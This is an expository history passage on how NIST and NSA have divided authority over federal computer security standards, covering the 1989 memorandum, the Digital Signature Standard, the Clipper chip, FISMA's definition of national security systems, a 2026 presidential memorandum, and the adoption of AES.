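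Robert Mosbacher, the Secretary of Commerce, replied on 28 February that none of this had changed the department's opinion. The paper he enclosed called the group indispensable and confirmed that the group considered all technical matters of mutual interest, since only the appeals had to involve national security. The paper also argued that Congress had left spending decisions to each agency. The committee had also asked for every document on the topics the group had discussed, but Mosbacher suggested waiting until his deputy had met the committee's leaders.

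His paper mentioned that nobody had yet used the appeals procedure. A few years later, officials of both agencies told OTA that no president had used his veto under the Act, which they took as a sign of how well the agencies worked together. This is weak evidence, because an unused appeal could equally mean that NIST gave way whenever NSA objected. The group's meetings were closed, so outsiders could not easily tell. OTA concluded that talks under the memorandum could delay, alter or end NIST's work on a standard without the notice and oversight that the law required. NIST and NSA disagreed, and said that NIST kept its full authority to issue standards. Outsiders could later judge that claim by the digital signature standard and the Clipper chip, which the group worked on in its first years.

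### Directive 42 and the 1991 bulletin

During this dispute, the White House was rewriting NSA's authority over national security systems. On 5 July 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed *National Security Directive 42*, which rescinded Directive 145 apart from some telecommunications protection work already under way.

Directive 42 kept the NSA Director as national manager and again required him to review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipment, but only for national security systems. It gave no authority to issue standards or run security programmes for any other system. Policies left over from Directive 145 no longer applied to computers covered by the Act, and the NSA Director had to coordinate with NIST as the Act required. Directive 42 therefore closed the gap that remained after the White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in 1987.

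The White House also changed who sat on the committees. An assistant secretary of defense chaired a new committee of 21 voting members, which would write the detailed rules for national security systems. Commerce had a vote on this committee, and NSA supplied its permanent staff. Commerce also joined the policy group above it whenever that group discussed the security of these systems, and the NSA Director attended those discussions as an observer. Directive 145 had given the Director a larger role in the top group and excluded Commerce from it.

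The directive has lasted. The *National Directive On Security of National Security Systems* (2004), a policy from the rule-writing committee, now called the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), still opens by citing it.

In a February 1991 bulletin, NIST described the result to other agencies as a clean division (NIST, 1991). NIST was responsible for standards and guidelines for unclassified systems, and NSA and its computer security centre for national security systems. Each agency had its own contact address. NIST would draw on NSA's expertise "as appropriate", and the only example it gave was the assessment of classified threats.

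On one point, the bulletin came close to what the committee's staff had asked for a year earlier. Under it, an agency that wanted NSA to assess an unclassified system should contact NIST first, and NSA would give priority to national security systems when choosing which requests to accept. NIST presented this as guidance on whom to contact, so NSA kept its right under the memorandum to respond to agencies directly.

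The bulletin's account of how NIST made its standards left out the memorandum, the Working Group, and the promise to consult NSA on everything cryptographic. A security manager who read it would have concluded that the two agencies worked separately, with occasional help from NSA. Most readers could not have checked the presidential directive, because it was classified. According to OTA, the NSC released a partial text in April 1992 to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group that had requested it in 1990.

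Directive 42 and the bulletin therefore settled who was responsible for which computers. They did not specify how much influence NSA should have over NIST's standards, and the agencies continued to follow the memorandum on that question.

### What replaced the memorandum

The memorandum long outlasted the dispute about it. The Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which the Act had created, listed it as a topic for 1991, and in 1994 OTA still knew of no changes to it. In 1994 the staff of the Security Policy Board, which President Clinton had created that year, proposed going much further than the memorandum by giving defence and intelligence agencies more authority over unclassified systems throughout the government. OTA warned in 1995 that this would conflict with the Act.

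NIST and NSA signed a second memorandum in 2010. Access Now, a digital rights group, says it built on the first by adding six agreements that widened the Working Group's purpose and gave NSA a larger part in setting standards. Access Now was campaigning against NSA's influence, so its view of how much that influence grew is open to dispute.

The relationship came under review again in 2014, after suspicions that NSA had planted a trap door in a random number generator that NIST had standardised. Two of the experts who advised NIST's outside review committee criticised how the agencies worked together. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) quotes Edward Felten, a computer scientist, as writing that NIST should use NSA's expertise but "must not defer to NSA on security-relevant decisions". Bart Preneel, a cryptographer, wanted NIST to revisit the memorandum and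 to make all its dealings with NSA public and documented. His second demand would reverse the 1989 procedure, in which the group worked before the public knew of a proposal.

The committee recommended that NIST be able to assess NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, on its own or with help from outside cryptographers. It also asked NIST's senior managers to seek changes to any requirement that kept NIST from developing the best standards independently. In slides from that October, NIST (2014) promised to acknowledge every NSA contribution to its guidance. It also reported that it had posted the memorandum publicly, and it listed a "re-evaluation" of the current one.

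It is unclear what came of that re-evaluation, or whether the 2010 memorandum is still in force. NIST (2016), the agency's page of documents from the review, was last updated in August 2025 and still lists a memorandum with NSA, but does not give its status. The firmer rules today are in the law that replaced the 1987 Act in 2002. That law keeps national security systems outside NIST's authority and still requires NIST to consult NSA about standards for other systems.

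## The signature standard and the Clipper chip, 1991 to 1998

NIST and NSA maintained that the 1989 memorandum left NIST in charge of civilian standards, but NSA designed the algorithms for two standards issued in the next five years. The Digital Signature Standard (DSS) lets people sign electronic documents. The Escrowed Encryption Standard, better known as Clipper after its chip, encrypted telephone calls and gave the government a way to decrypt them.

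### An algorithm that signs and encrypts

Two people who use DES need the same key, so they first have to exchange it in secret. Public-key cryptography removes that need by giving each person a pair of keys, one private and one published. The most widely accepted public-key algorithm around 1990 was RSA, named after its inventors Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman.

RSA can both sign and encrypt. In an example with tiny numbers, Alice's private key is 7, her public key is 3, and every result is the remainder after division by 33. To sign a document whose hash is 4, she raises 4 to the seventh power and gets 16. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 16, which gives 4. To send Alice the number 4 in secret, a stranger cubes it and gets 31, and only Alice can raise 31 to the seventh power to recover 4. Real keys use numbers more than a hundred digits long.

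That secret number could be a DES key. If everyone published an RSA key for signatures, any two strangers could use the same keys to set up an encrypted conversation. NIST said publicly that it refused RSA because RSA was patented and it wanted a royalty-free standard. But the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that government sources gave another reason, that RSA would make it easy to distribute DES keys.

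NSA's alternative, the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), only signs. It relies on a large prime number *p*, called the modulus, a smaller prime *q* that divides *p* − 1, and a public number *g*. The signer picks a private number *x* and publishes *y* = *g*ˣ mod *p*, where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. Computing *y* is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to get from *y* back to *x* when *p* is large enough. To sign a hash *h*, the signer picks a fresh random number *k* and computes two numbers:

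*r* = (*g*ᵏ mod *p*) mod *q*

*s* = (*h* + *xr*)/*k* mod *q*

The recipient computes *a* = *h*/*s* and *b* = *r*/*s*, both mod *q*, and accepts the signature if (*g*ᵃ*y*ᵇ mod *p*) mod *q* equals *r*. This works because *a* + *xb* equals *k*, so the recipient can compute *g*ᵏ as *g*ᵃ*y*ᵇ without learning *k* or *x*. The check only determines whether the signature is valid. Unlike RSA's, it does not recover the original number from a scrambled one, so it cannot be used directly to send a key.

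The restriction had a gap, because DSA is a variant of ElGamal, an older scheme that can encrypt, and the DSS describes how to generate the special numbers that such a scheme needs. The National Research Council committee called the standard a "road map" to an encryption standard. But a company would still have had to build the encryption itself, and no federal standard would have made its product compatible with others.

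### Eighteen meetings

NBS first asked for public-key algorithms in June 1982. It dropped the project at NSA's request, according to a 1987 NIST memo cited in GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993). In May 1989, weeks after the directors signed the memorandum, NIST tried again through the Technical Working Group. It wanted a public, unclassified algorithm that worked in both software and hardware and, preferably, handled both signatures and key distribution. NIST's members favoured RSA, but when NSA briefed them seven months after their first request, they noted that NSA had excluded it.

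The public learned about these meetings through a lawsuit. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), the campaign group that had obtained part of Directive 42, asked NIST for its records on the DSS in August 1991. NIST refused the request in full and, according to CPSR, did not disclose that it held papers from NSA. NIST admitted only after CPSR sued that NSA had developed the algorithm. In spring 1993 NIST released papers that NSA had heavily censored, and CPSR's lawyer David Sobel quoted from them in EPIC's *New NIST/NSA Revelations*.

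By January 1990 the group's members had acknowledged that their search for a publicly known algorithm was failing. In March NSA presented a classified proposal, with a position paper explaining its choice. The algorithm was meant for unclassified civilian documents, but the paper was marked TOP SECRET CODEWORD, so senior NIST officials needed the right clearance and had to read it at NSA. In July NIST's three members told their director, John Lyons, that the group had met 18 times in 13 months, that more talks would achieve little, and that somebody had to decide. A NIST memo on patents that October included the phrase "if we ever get our NSA problem settled".

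NIST's technical staff disagreed with NSA for more than a year before NIST settled the dispute by proposing NSA's algorithm. The memorandum allowed the agencies to take the dispute to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, but neither did, and GAO found that they had never done so with any dispute.

Clinton Brooks of NSA objected that the released papers were misleading, because NIST's managers and NSA had agreed at other levels. Lynn McNulty, who ran computer security at NIST, insisted that "NIST made the final choice". The Office of Technology Assessment's *Evolution of the Digital Signature Standard*, an appendix to its 1994 study, records both. Both statements may well be true, but they don't show that NIST was free to choose RSA. NIST's managers were probably choosing between NSA's algorithm and no standard.

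NIST gave way on another project with much less argument. In 1989 it asked NSA to help it write a standard for generating unpredictable DES keys. NSA disapproved and gave no help, so NIST dropped the project. According to a NIST memo that GAO reviewed, NSA's chief concern was that the standard would help private companies build stronger key-management systems, which was close to what Congress had expected a civilian standard to do.

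But NIST could refuse NSA. In 1987 NSA recommended limiting DES to electronic financial transactions, and NIST renewed the standard the next year without that limit. Banks and other users already depended on DES, and about twenty vendors sold products using it. A signature standard had no such users to defend it while the agencies argued. NSA therefore had the most influence over standards that did not yet exist. Under the memorandum, the Working Group was to review techniques at that stage.

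### The public's turn

NIST published *A Proposed Federal Information Processing Standard for Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* in the *Federal Register* on 30 August 1991. In the notice, NIST said it had considered national security and law enforcement, which puzzled CPSR because a digital signature does not conceal information from the police. In *Who Holds the Keys?*, Rivest, who had a commercial interest in RSA, welcomed the government's recognition of public-key cryptography but said the notice should be called the NIST/NSA proposal.

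Comments on the proposed Digital Signature Standard (DSS) ran 90 to 13 against it. IBM, Apple, Lotus and Microsoft had already licensed RSA, so they would have had to support one signature system for the government and another for everyone else. RSA was also faster at checking signatures, which matters because a customer signs an electronic cheque once but a bank might check the signature many times. In March 1992 the Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board asked for a national review of cryptography policy and resolved, though not unanimously, that the Secretary of Commerce should wait for the result before approving the DSS.

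The most serious technical complaint was about the modulus, which the draft fixed at 512 bits. GAO testified in May 1992 that this protection was so weak that requiring agencies to use it might serve no practical purpose. Starting that July, export rules offered quicker review to mass-market software whose RSA keys were no longer than 512 bits. The government was proposing to protect its own signatures with a modulus the same size as the keys it was willing to let foreigners use for secrecy. NSA's interest in weak foreign encryption was a good reason to ask whether it chose the length because it was weak, but no public document shows that it did.

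NIST gave way to the critics on the size of the modulus. Outside reviewers had found this weakness within months, after two years of classified meetings had left it in place. NIST's revised draft of February 1993 allowed a modulus of up to 1,024 bits, at which the best general attacks require millions of times more computation. In 1999 researchers factored a 512-bit RSA number, a task roughly as hard as breaking the original DSS, so agencies that had adopted the first draft would soon have had to replace it.

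A patent dispute delayed the standard for another year. Public Key Partners, which included RSA Data Security, claimed that the DSS infringed patents it controlled. In June 1993 NIST proposed to settle by giving Public Key Partners an exclusive licence to the government's patent on DSA. Companies that sold products using the standard would have paid royalties until 2010, and the standard would have lost the advantage NIST had claimed for it over RSA. Most potential users objected, the Clinton administration decided that signatures had to be royalty-free, and the deal collapsed.

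The Secretary of Commerce approved the DSS as FIPS 186 in May 1994, when a patent lawsuit was still possible and the national review was two years from completion. The public had strengthened the standard but had not changed its purpose, and the government still had no public-key standard for exchanging secret keys.

### How Clipper worked

Papers from the Commerce Department and the FBI suggest that this omission was deliberate. According to CPSR's *New Docs Reveal NSA Involvement in Digital Telephony Proposal* (1993), the FBI viewed the DSS as the "first step in our plan to deal with the encryption issue". On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, its own answer to that issue.

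NSA had offered the technique to NIST in 1990, but NIST rejected it because the algorithm was secret and would not work in software. In 1993, President Clinton directed NIST to write a standard for it anyway. He overruled NIST publicly and in his own name, unlike the Working Group, which could delay NIST privately. In that respect, Clipper was closer than the DSS to what Congress had intended in 1987.

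The chip used Skipjack, a cipher that NSA began designing in 1985 and the government classified as secret. Like DES, it encrypts 64-bit blocks, but with 32 rounds instead of 16 and an 80-bit key instead of a 56-bit one, according to *Clipper Chip Technology*, a technical note on the design. Trying every Skipjack key therefore takes about 17 million times as long as trying every DES key. At the speed of EFF's 1998 machine, the average search would take roughly 200,000 years.

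The government had another way to decrypt calls. At the start of a call, the two telephones established a temporary session key. Each chip had its own serial number and permanent unit key. The chip encrypted the session key with its unit key, attached the serial number and a 16-bit checksum, and encrypted the result with a "family" key common to all the chips. It sent this package, the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the conversation. The receiving chip was supposed to work only if the checksum was correct.

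To listen to a call, the police would go through these steps:

1. They obtain legal authority for a wiretap and record the encrypted call, including the access field.
2. They unlock the access field with the family key and read the chip's serial number.
3. They send the serial number and proof of their authority to two escrow agents, each of which holds one component of the chip's unit key. One component alone reveals nothing about the key.
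4. They combine the two components, recover the unit key and use it to unlock the session key, which decrypts the call.

In February 1994 the administration named two escrow agents, a Treasury office and NIST. NIST would therefore both write the standard and hold half of every key. Splitting the keys protected people against a single dishonest employee, but both agents belonged to the executive branch, as did the police agencies that would request the keys.

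The scheme depended on keeping Skipjack secret, because anyone who knew the cipher could have built a device that used it without the access field. The government could also fall back on patent law. Examiners accepted its patent application for Skipjack in March 1995, but a secrecy order kept the patent from issuing. If somebody took a chip apart and published the cipher, the government could lift the order, receive the patent and control other people's products that used the cipher.

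### Five reviewers and hundreds of critics

To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts study Skipjack. One of them was Walter Tuchman, who had led the design of DES. In July 1993 they reported that they saw no significant risk that Skipjack could be broken by a shortcut. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, and each extra bit doubled the work of searching for it. They calculated that, if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 36 years before searching for a Skipjack key cost as little as searching for a DES key did then. They added that the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy.

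All five were competent to judge a cipher, but they had only weeks and relied partly on NSA's account of its own tests. Their report covered only the cipher, not the rest of the system. Readers could not repeat the work, so they had to trust the report, much as people at the 1976 workshop had to take Tuchman's word about DES.

NIST published the proposed standard on 30 July 1993 and took comments until 28 September. Seven federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals complained that it had not announced the details of the escrow system. Nobody knew yet who would hold the keys, and commenters asked what would stop the police from using a key after a wiretap order expired. A member of NIST's own advisory board called the notice "content-free". NIST (1994) replied that the document was a technical standard for electronic devices. It added that the standard was voluntary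 and that the administration would not propose a law to limit other encryption.

The Secretary approved Clipper as FIPS 185 on 9 February 1994. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) refers to the cipher and the method for making the access field but specifies neither, because both were classified. Comments on the DSS had led NIST to lengthen its modulus, but comments on the EES could hardly lead to a technical improvement because the commenters had no design to examine.

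Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a prototype and found a way to defeat the wiretap access. The checksum in the access field had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random fields to a chip until it accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average with the prototype. The receiving chip would then accept the forged field, but the police could not use it to decrypt what criminals had encrypted with Skipjack.

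### Why few people bought it

The Clipper standard was legally voluntary, but the administration hoped to make it the normal choice by using the government's buying power. Officials told the National Research Council committee that federal purchases would lower the chip's price, and that people who bought it to talk to the government would then use it with each other. They had also persuaded AT&T in 1992 to build a secure telephone around the technology.

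Buyers had little reason to adopt the Clipper chip. Banks and companies could already buy DES products for which no government agency kept keys. Foreign customers had even less reason to want a telephone whose calls the U.S. government could decrypt. Software companies could not use a secret cipher, because anyone could recover it by taking their programs apart. Careful criminals could encrypt a message with another cipher before passing it to the chip, so the police would decrypt one layer and find another underneath.

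The voluntary approach avoided a fight over banning other ciphers, but it let the people the police most wanted to listen in on choose a different product. The committee believed that outlawing those products would not have solved the problem, because millions of people already used unescrowed encryption and could easily get more from abroad.

In June 1994, four months after the approval, NIST hosted a workshop on several alternative forms of key escrow. Oldehoeft and Branstad summarised the workshop in *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption*. The administration kept promoting escrow and planned new standards to extend it to stored data. NIST withdrew FIPS 185 in October 2015, when Skipjack was no longer an approved cipher.

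### The advice to Congress

OTA published its study, which criticized the memorandum, in September 1994, while both standards were new. OTA told Congress that Congress had a vital role in cryptography policy and that the government needed to make that policy more openly. The options it gave included halting the spread of key escrow until Congress had reviewed the policy, reconsidering where to place the escrow agents, and setting criminal penalties for misusing the keys.

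OTA also thought NIST was too weak for its job. It wrote in a 1995 update that there had been no serious, sustained effort since 1987 to build a centre of information-security expertise outside the defence and intelligence agencies. In 1994, a National Research Council board that assessed NIST had similarly described NIST's computer security division as "severely understaffed and underfunded".

Congress had asked the National Research Council for the broader study that the advisory board wanted. Thirteen of the 16 members of the Council's committee had security clearances and saw classified material. They concluded that such material mattered for particular operations but was not essential to the debate, which Congress could hold in public. Their conclusion undercuts the usual reason for making these decisions in closed meetings, especially since they had seen the classified material themselves.

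The committee recommended that:

- no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States;
- Congress and the executive should make policy through open discussion;
- federal standards should follow industry practice as far as possible, using algorithms that outsiders can examine;
- the government should relax export controls but not abolish them.

Herb Lin, who directed the study, said in Nextgov/FCW's *NRC report urges shift in info security policies* (1996) that the idea was "to use market forces rather than fight them". In its chapter on the two agencies, the committee took no side on the memorandum. It noted that critics thought the memorandum gave NSA too much authority and that defenders considered it faithful to the 1987 Act. But the committee's advice on standards would have led NIST to propose RSA in 1991 and never to propose a secret cipher.

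### The government's defence

A NIST representative told GAO that the agency had too few resources to develop and evaluate algorithms without help. The budget figures support this. But the lack of resources is a better excuse for consulting NSA than for deferring to it on RSA, which outside cryptographers had been studying since 1978. NIST did not need to design anything, and experts in universities and companies could have helped it evaluate RSA, but the Working Group's secrecy kept them out until NIST had made its choice.

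The government also argued that NSA's designs were good, and McNulty cited NSA's approval of the DSS for some classified data as proof. The algorithms mostly justify that confidence. NSA had also designed the hash function that NIST issued for use with the DSS in 1993. After NSA researchers found a flaw in it, NIST announced a correction in April 1994. Four years later, two French cryptographers published an attack that worked better than brute force on the original version but failed on the corrected one. NSA had used private knowledge to strengthen a civilian standard, as it had allowed IBM to do with DES. The 512-bit modulus and the access field were much weaker, and outsiders found the problems with both.

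The defence is strong for Clipper on police access, because the White House announced that access on the first day and anyone who disliked it could buy something else. The defence is weaker for the DSS. Everyone could see that the standard did not encrypt, but NIST did not explain that NSA and the FBI had wanted it that way, and NIST concealed who had written the algorithm until CPSR sued.

In June 1998 NSA declassified Skipjack, which let cryptographers test the claims about it. Biham, Shamir and a colleague soon found an attack faster than exhaustive search on a version with 31 of the 32 rounds, leaving a thin security margin, but nobody found a practical shortcut for breaking the full cipher. The five reviewers had been right that Skipjack was strong and that its strength did not depend on secrecy. NSA released it so that companies could write software compatible with the Defense Department's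 encryption cards. NIST had asked for a public algorithm that worked in software back in 1990.

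## The legal line since 2002: which systems fall to NSA

Congress replaced the 1987 Act in December 2002 with the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which kept the division between NIST and NSA but rewrote most of the rules around it. Congress revised FISMA with the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014*.

### What FISMA kept and changed

NIST still drafts the standards for civilian systems, the Secretary of Commerce issues them, and the President can personally veto them. But the law no longer uses the contested category of "sensitive" information. FISMA covers all of an agency's operations and assets outside national security systems, so nobody has to decide whether a file is sensitive before NIST's rules apply to it.

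FISMA also ended the waivers. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary must now make minimum security requirements compulsory and can no longer leave every standard voluntary. The Secretary has six months to decide on each standard that NIST submits.

For almost twenty years, the Code named the director of OMB, rather than the Secretary of Commerce, as the official who issued the standards. Congress had passed two versions of the reform within a month. The Homeland Security Act of November 2002 gave the job to the director, and FISMA, in December, gave it to the Secretary. The November law took effect later, so the Code printed its version until Congress restored the Secretary in August 2022. The confusion seems to have mattered little. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Security*, a 2004 guide for Congress, already described the Secretary as issuing the standards.

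OMB is responsible for making agencies comply, so it oversees their security policies and can use their budgets as leverage. Since 2014 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the programme from day to day, according to *Federal Information Security Modernization Act*, an overview by CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. DHS can issue binding operational directives, which order civilian agencies to deal with a particular threat or weakness, and OMB can revise or repeal them. These directives do not apply to national security systems.

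NSA lost its special role in drafting civilian standards, at least on paper. The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Computer standards program*, no longer singles out NSA's technical guidelines. It requires NIST to consult NSA along with OMB, DHS, the Government Accountability Office, and the Defense and Energy Departments. This consultation is meant to avoid duplicated work and keep civilian standards "complementary" with those for national security systems. As before, NSA can advise but cannot hold up a draft.

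NIST must also let the public comment, and it must send the Secretary the recommendations of its advisory board, on which the U.S. Code still gives NSA at least one seat. But NIST does not have to publish what NSA tells it, so NSA can still persuade it in private, as it did over the signature standard.

### The definition

Everything on NSA's side depends on what counts as a national security system. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* start with any information or telecommunications system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation runs on its behalf. Such a system is a national security system if it meets any one of these conditions:

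- It involves intelligence activities.
- It involves cryptologic activities (making or breaking codes) related to national security.
- It involves the command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system.
- It is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions", unless its purpose is routine administration and business, such as payroll, finance, logistics or personnel management.
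- The agency protects it at all times under the procedures for classified information.

The exception for routine administration qualifies only the fifth condition. The Congressional Research Service summarised it as if it applied to the whole definition, which would misclassify some systems. For example, if an intelligence agency runs its payroll on a permanently classified network, that payroll system is a national security system, because the last condition has no exception for routine work. But the last condition also requires that a system be protected as classified "at all times", so an ordinary office server does not become a national security system when someone emails a secret document to it by mistake.

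FISMA required NIST to write a guide to this test with the Defense Department, including NSA. NIST published it as Special Publication 800-59, *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003). NIST explains that the guide only helps agencies work out which of their systems qualify and sets no requirements for national security systems. The guide gives the legal basis for each term and a checklist for agencies to complete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian agency, still includes that checklist in *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*, its list of guidance for approving systems.

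### Three systems

A tax database is the easiest case. It is not used for intelligence, cryptologic or military work, and the tax authority does not run it under the rules for classified information, so it falls under NIST's standards, OMB's oversight and DHS's directives. The sensitivity of the data does not change this, even though their exposure could hurt millions of people. If an intelligence agency copied some of the records to a classified network, the copy would be on a national security system, while the original would stay under NIST's rules.

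A Defense Department payroll system is also outside the definition, provided that it is unclassified and used only to pay people. Congress named payroll in the exception to rule out the argument that such a system is critical to a military mission because soldiers will not fight for long without pay.

An unclassified logistics system is harder to categorize because Congress also named logistics in the exception, so the answer depends on what the system is for. Ordering office furniture for bases is routine business. A system that directs fuel and ammunition to units in combat is directly critical to a military mission, and it would be odd to call that routine administration. It is probably a national security system, even though nothing in it is secret. Many real systems do both jobs, and the statute has no rule for dividing them, so the agency that owns the system has to decide which category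 it falls into. That decision determines whose cryptographic requirements apply.

### The rules on NSA's side

FISMA left standards for national security systems to other laws and to the President. Until 2026 the main source of those standards was Directive 42. Under it, the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) wrote the general rules, and the NSA Director, as National Manager, approved cryptography and equipment.

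CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), its instruction on choosing safeguards, builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls. The two sides therefore share much of their ordinary security practice, such as how to choose and document safeguards. Where an earlier edition of the instruction differed from NIST's documents, the instruction took precedence, according to CNSS (2014).

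President Biden gave the National Manager a new power in January 2022. The powers that the Congressional Research Service had listed in 2004 included approving standards and evaluating systems, but not ordering another agency to repair a particular system. The White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022) let the NSA Director issue two kinds of order:

- An emergency directive dealt with a substantial threat, or with intelligence that an adversary was able and intending to attack.
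- A binding operational directive dealt with any known or reasonably suspected threat or weakness. For military and intelligence systems, the Director had to coordinate it with the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence.

Either kind of directive could require "any lawful action" in the operation of a system. The White House modelled the operational directives on those of DHS, as it explained in *President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2022). If someone found a flaw in a remote-access program used by both military and civilian offices, DHS could order the civilian offices to install a fix, and NSA could order the same for national security systems. Each agency had to send its directives to the other, and the recipient had seven days to tell the national security adviser whether it would adopt the same requirements.

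NSA still could not decide by itself which systems it governed, because each agency decided that for its own systems. If the NSA Director disagreed with an agency's choice, he had to raise it with the agency's head. He could then ask the head to report the disagreement to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, for systems in their jurisdictions. If a system was purely civilian, NSA could do little more than try to persuade the agency.

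Congress put part of this arrangement into law that December. A note to the U.S. Code section *National security systems* requires intelligence agencies to meet minimum cybersecurity requirements that the National Manager sets and reviews at least every two years. The head of an intelligence agency may use the National Manager's procedures to exempt a system, but Congress receives a yearly report on the exemptions.

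### The 2026 memorandum

President Trump rescinded both Directive 42 and National Security Memorandum 8 on 12 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The new memorandum keeps CNSS and the National Manager, but CNSS now issues the standing directives, and NSA keeps only the power to issue emergency ones. The memorandum gave CNSS 90 days, until 10 September, to decide which of NSA's existing operational directives to carry over into its own. NSA was then to rescind the originals as appropriate.

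CNSS has shrunk from 21 voting members to four, who represent the Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and NSA, with a member of the National Security Council staff as chair. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, lost its vote on the rules for national security systems, and its secretary may now only recommend an adviser. The document that removed Commerce's vote also gave NIST's standards more weight by requiring these systems to at least match the protection in those standards unless CNSS decides otherwise. GovCIO's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems* reports that this raises the requirements for contractors and vendors.

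The memorandum makes a CNSS policy, or interim guidance from the National Manager, the standard for commercial cryptography in national security systems, so the change does not put NIST in charge of cryptography for those systems. Because NSA still supplies the committee's permanent staff and its Director remains the "cryptologic authority", NSA appears to have about as much influence over the choice of algorithms as before.

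The memorandum also makes the Defense payroll system harder to classify. Like its 2022 predecessor, it adds two groups of systems from the 2014 Act to the FISMA definition. The 2022 memorandum called them "all other" Defense and intelligence systems, but the 2014 Act describes them more narrowly, as systems holding information whose theft, alteration or destruction would have a debilitating impact on the mission of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. A payroll failure that left the armed forces unpaid for months might meet that test.

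If it does, the system must follow CNSS and NSA directives. But the U.S. Code exempts a system from the Secretary of Commerce's standards only if it meets FISMA's own definition, and a presidential memorandum cannot change that. The payroll system would then have to satisfy both sets of rules, and CNSS presumably could not excuse it from a binding NIST standard.

### Where the two sides mix

The division is less clear for contractors. FISMA defines national security systems by the work they do, so a company that runs a weapons network for the Pentagon and a benefits database for a civilian agency has to follow two sets of rules, possibly with the same engineers in the same building. The National Law Review lists cloud providers, managed security firms and systems integrators as common examples of businesses that the 2026 memorandum affects. The definition in procurement law, in the U.S. Code's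 *Applicability to national security systems* (2023), covers systems "operated by the Federal Government" and does not mention contractors. A contractor's system could therefore be a national security system under FISMA but arguably not under procurement law.

Some agencies own both kinds of system. The Treasury's tax database follows NIST's standards, while its classified systems follow CNSS's rules. The 2026 memorandum gave OMB the job of checking, with NSA's support, that those classified systems comply, except in the Treasury's intelligence office. NSA may assign staff to the OMB office that does the checking, and it may assess civilian agencies' national security systems directly. It must advise an agency's chief information officer before examining a system, but the memorandum does not require that officer's consent.

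Each agency must also keep an inventory of its national security systems, including a count of its ordinary ones, and make it available to NSA. The memorandum ordered CNSS to set up a working group to determine which systems in civilian agencies are national security systems. The order implies that agencies still do not apply the test consistently, 23 years after the NIST guide.

National security systems and other federal systems can be connected even when inventories list them separately. A cross-domain solution is a device that passes selected data between systems with different levels of security, for example from an open network to a secret one. An intruder on the open side may be able to attack the secret side through it. The 2022 memorandum therefore required agencies to tell NSA about a break-in if the affected network hosted such a device and either side of the device connected to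 a national security system. This requirement covered even ordinary civilian networks that NSA did not otherwise govern.

Products move most easily between civilian and national security systems, because manufacturers prefer to build one version for every customer. The law encourages this by directing NIST to favour standards that commercial products can meet. The 2022 memorandum did the same for national security systems by requiring agencies to use public cryptographic standards approved by NSA unless a mission had special needs. When both sides buy the same product, a flaw in a NIST algorithm can expose military traffic as well as tax records, so NSA has a reason to want NIST's algorithms to be strong. Shared products also give NSA influence over civilian buyers, though it has no authority over them, because a manufacturer that wants military customers will build what NSA approves and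 sell it to everyone else.

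## Suite B and its first replacement, 2001 to 2018

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that NIST chose to replace DES, is the clearest case of an algorithm that serves both civilian and national security systems. NIST began the project in January 1997 and ran it in the open, unlike the work on the signature standard. That September it asked for an unclassified, publicly disclosed cipher that anyone in the world could use without royalties. The cipher had to encrypt 128-bit blocks and accept keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

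NIST received fifteen candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard from twelve countries and invited cryptographers everywhere to attack them. The second round, on five finalists, drew 136 sets of comments, all of which NIST posted on its website (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*). The NSA advised NIST by simulating the finalists in hardware, and its report became public in May 2000, according to NIST. In October 2000, NIST announced that it had picked Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen (Jackson, 2000, *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard*). The cipher became FIPS 197 in November 2001.

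AES arranges each block as an array of 16 bytes and runs 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length. Each round replaces every byte using an S-box, shifts the rows of the array, mixes the columns (except in the last round) and XORs in part of the key. Daemen and Rijmen published how they had built the S-box. NSA had asked IBM not to publish this for DES. Even the shortest AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. At the speed of EFF's 1998 machine, finding the key would take about 60 billion billion years on average.

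### A public cipher for secrets

FIPS 197 covered only unclassified data, and agencies soon asked whether they could use AES for classified data too. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which writes the rules for those systems, answered in June. Its *National Policy on the Use of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2003) judged all three key lengths strong enough for information up to SECRET and required 192- or 256-bit keys for TOP SECRET. NSA also had to review and certify each product before an agency could buy it, because a manufacturer can implement a sound cipher badly and a user can mishandle the keys.

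The government had long assumed that its secrets needed secret ciphers. An enemy has to find out how a secret cipher works before attacking it. Foreign governments also cannot copy a strong cipher they have never seen, so NSA has a better chance of reading their messages. But few people can check a secret design, and somebody has to guard the equipment wherever it goes. Secrecy would have added little to AES, because the design was already public and cryptographers from many countries had studied it in full and failed to break it.

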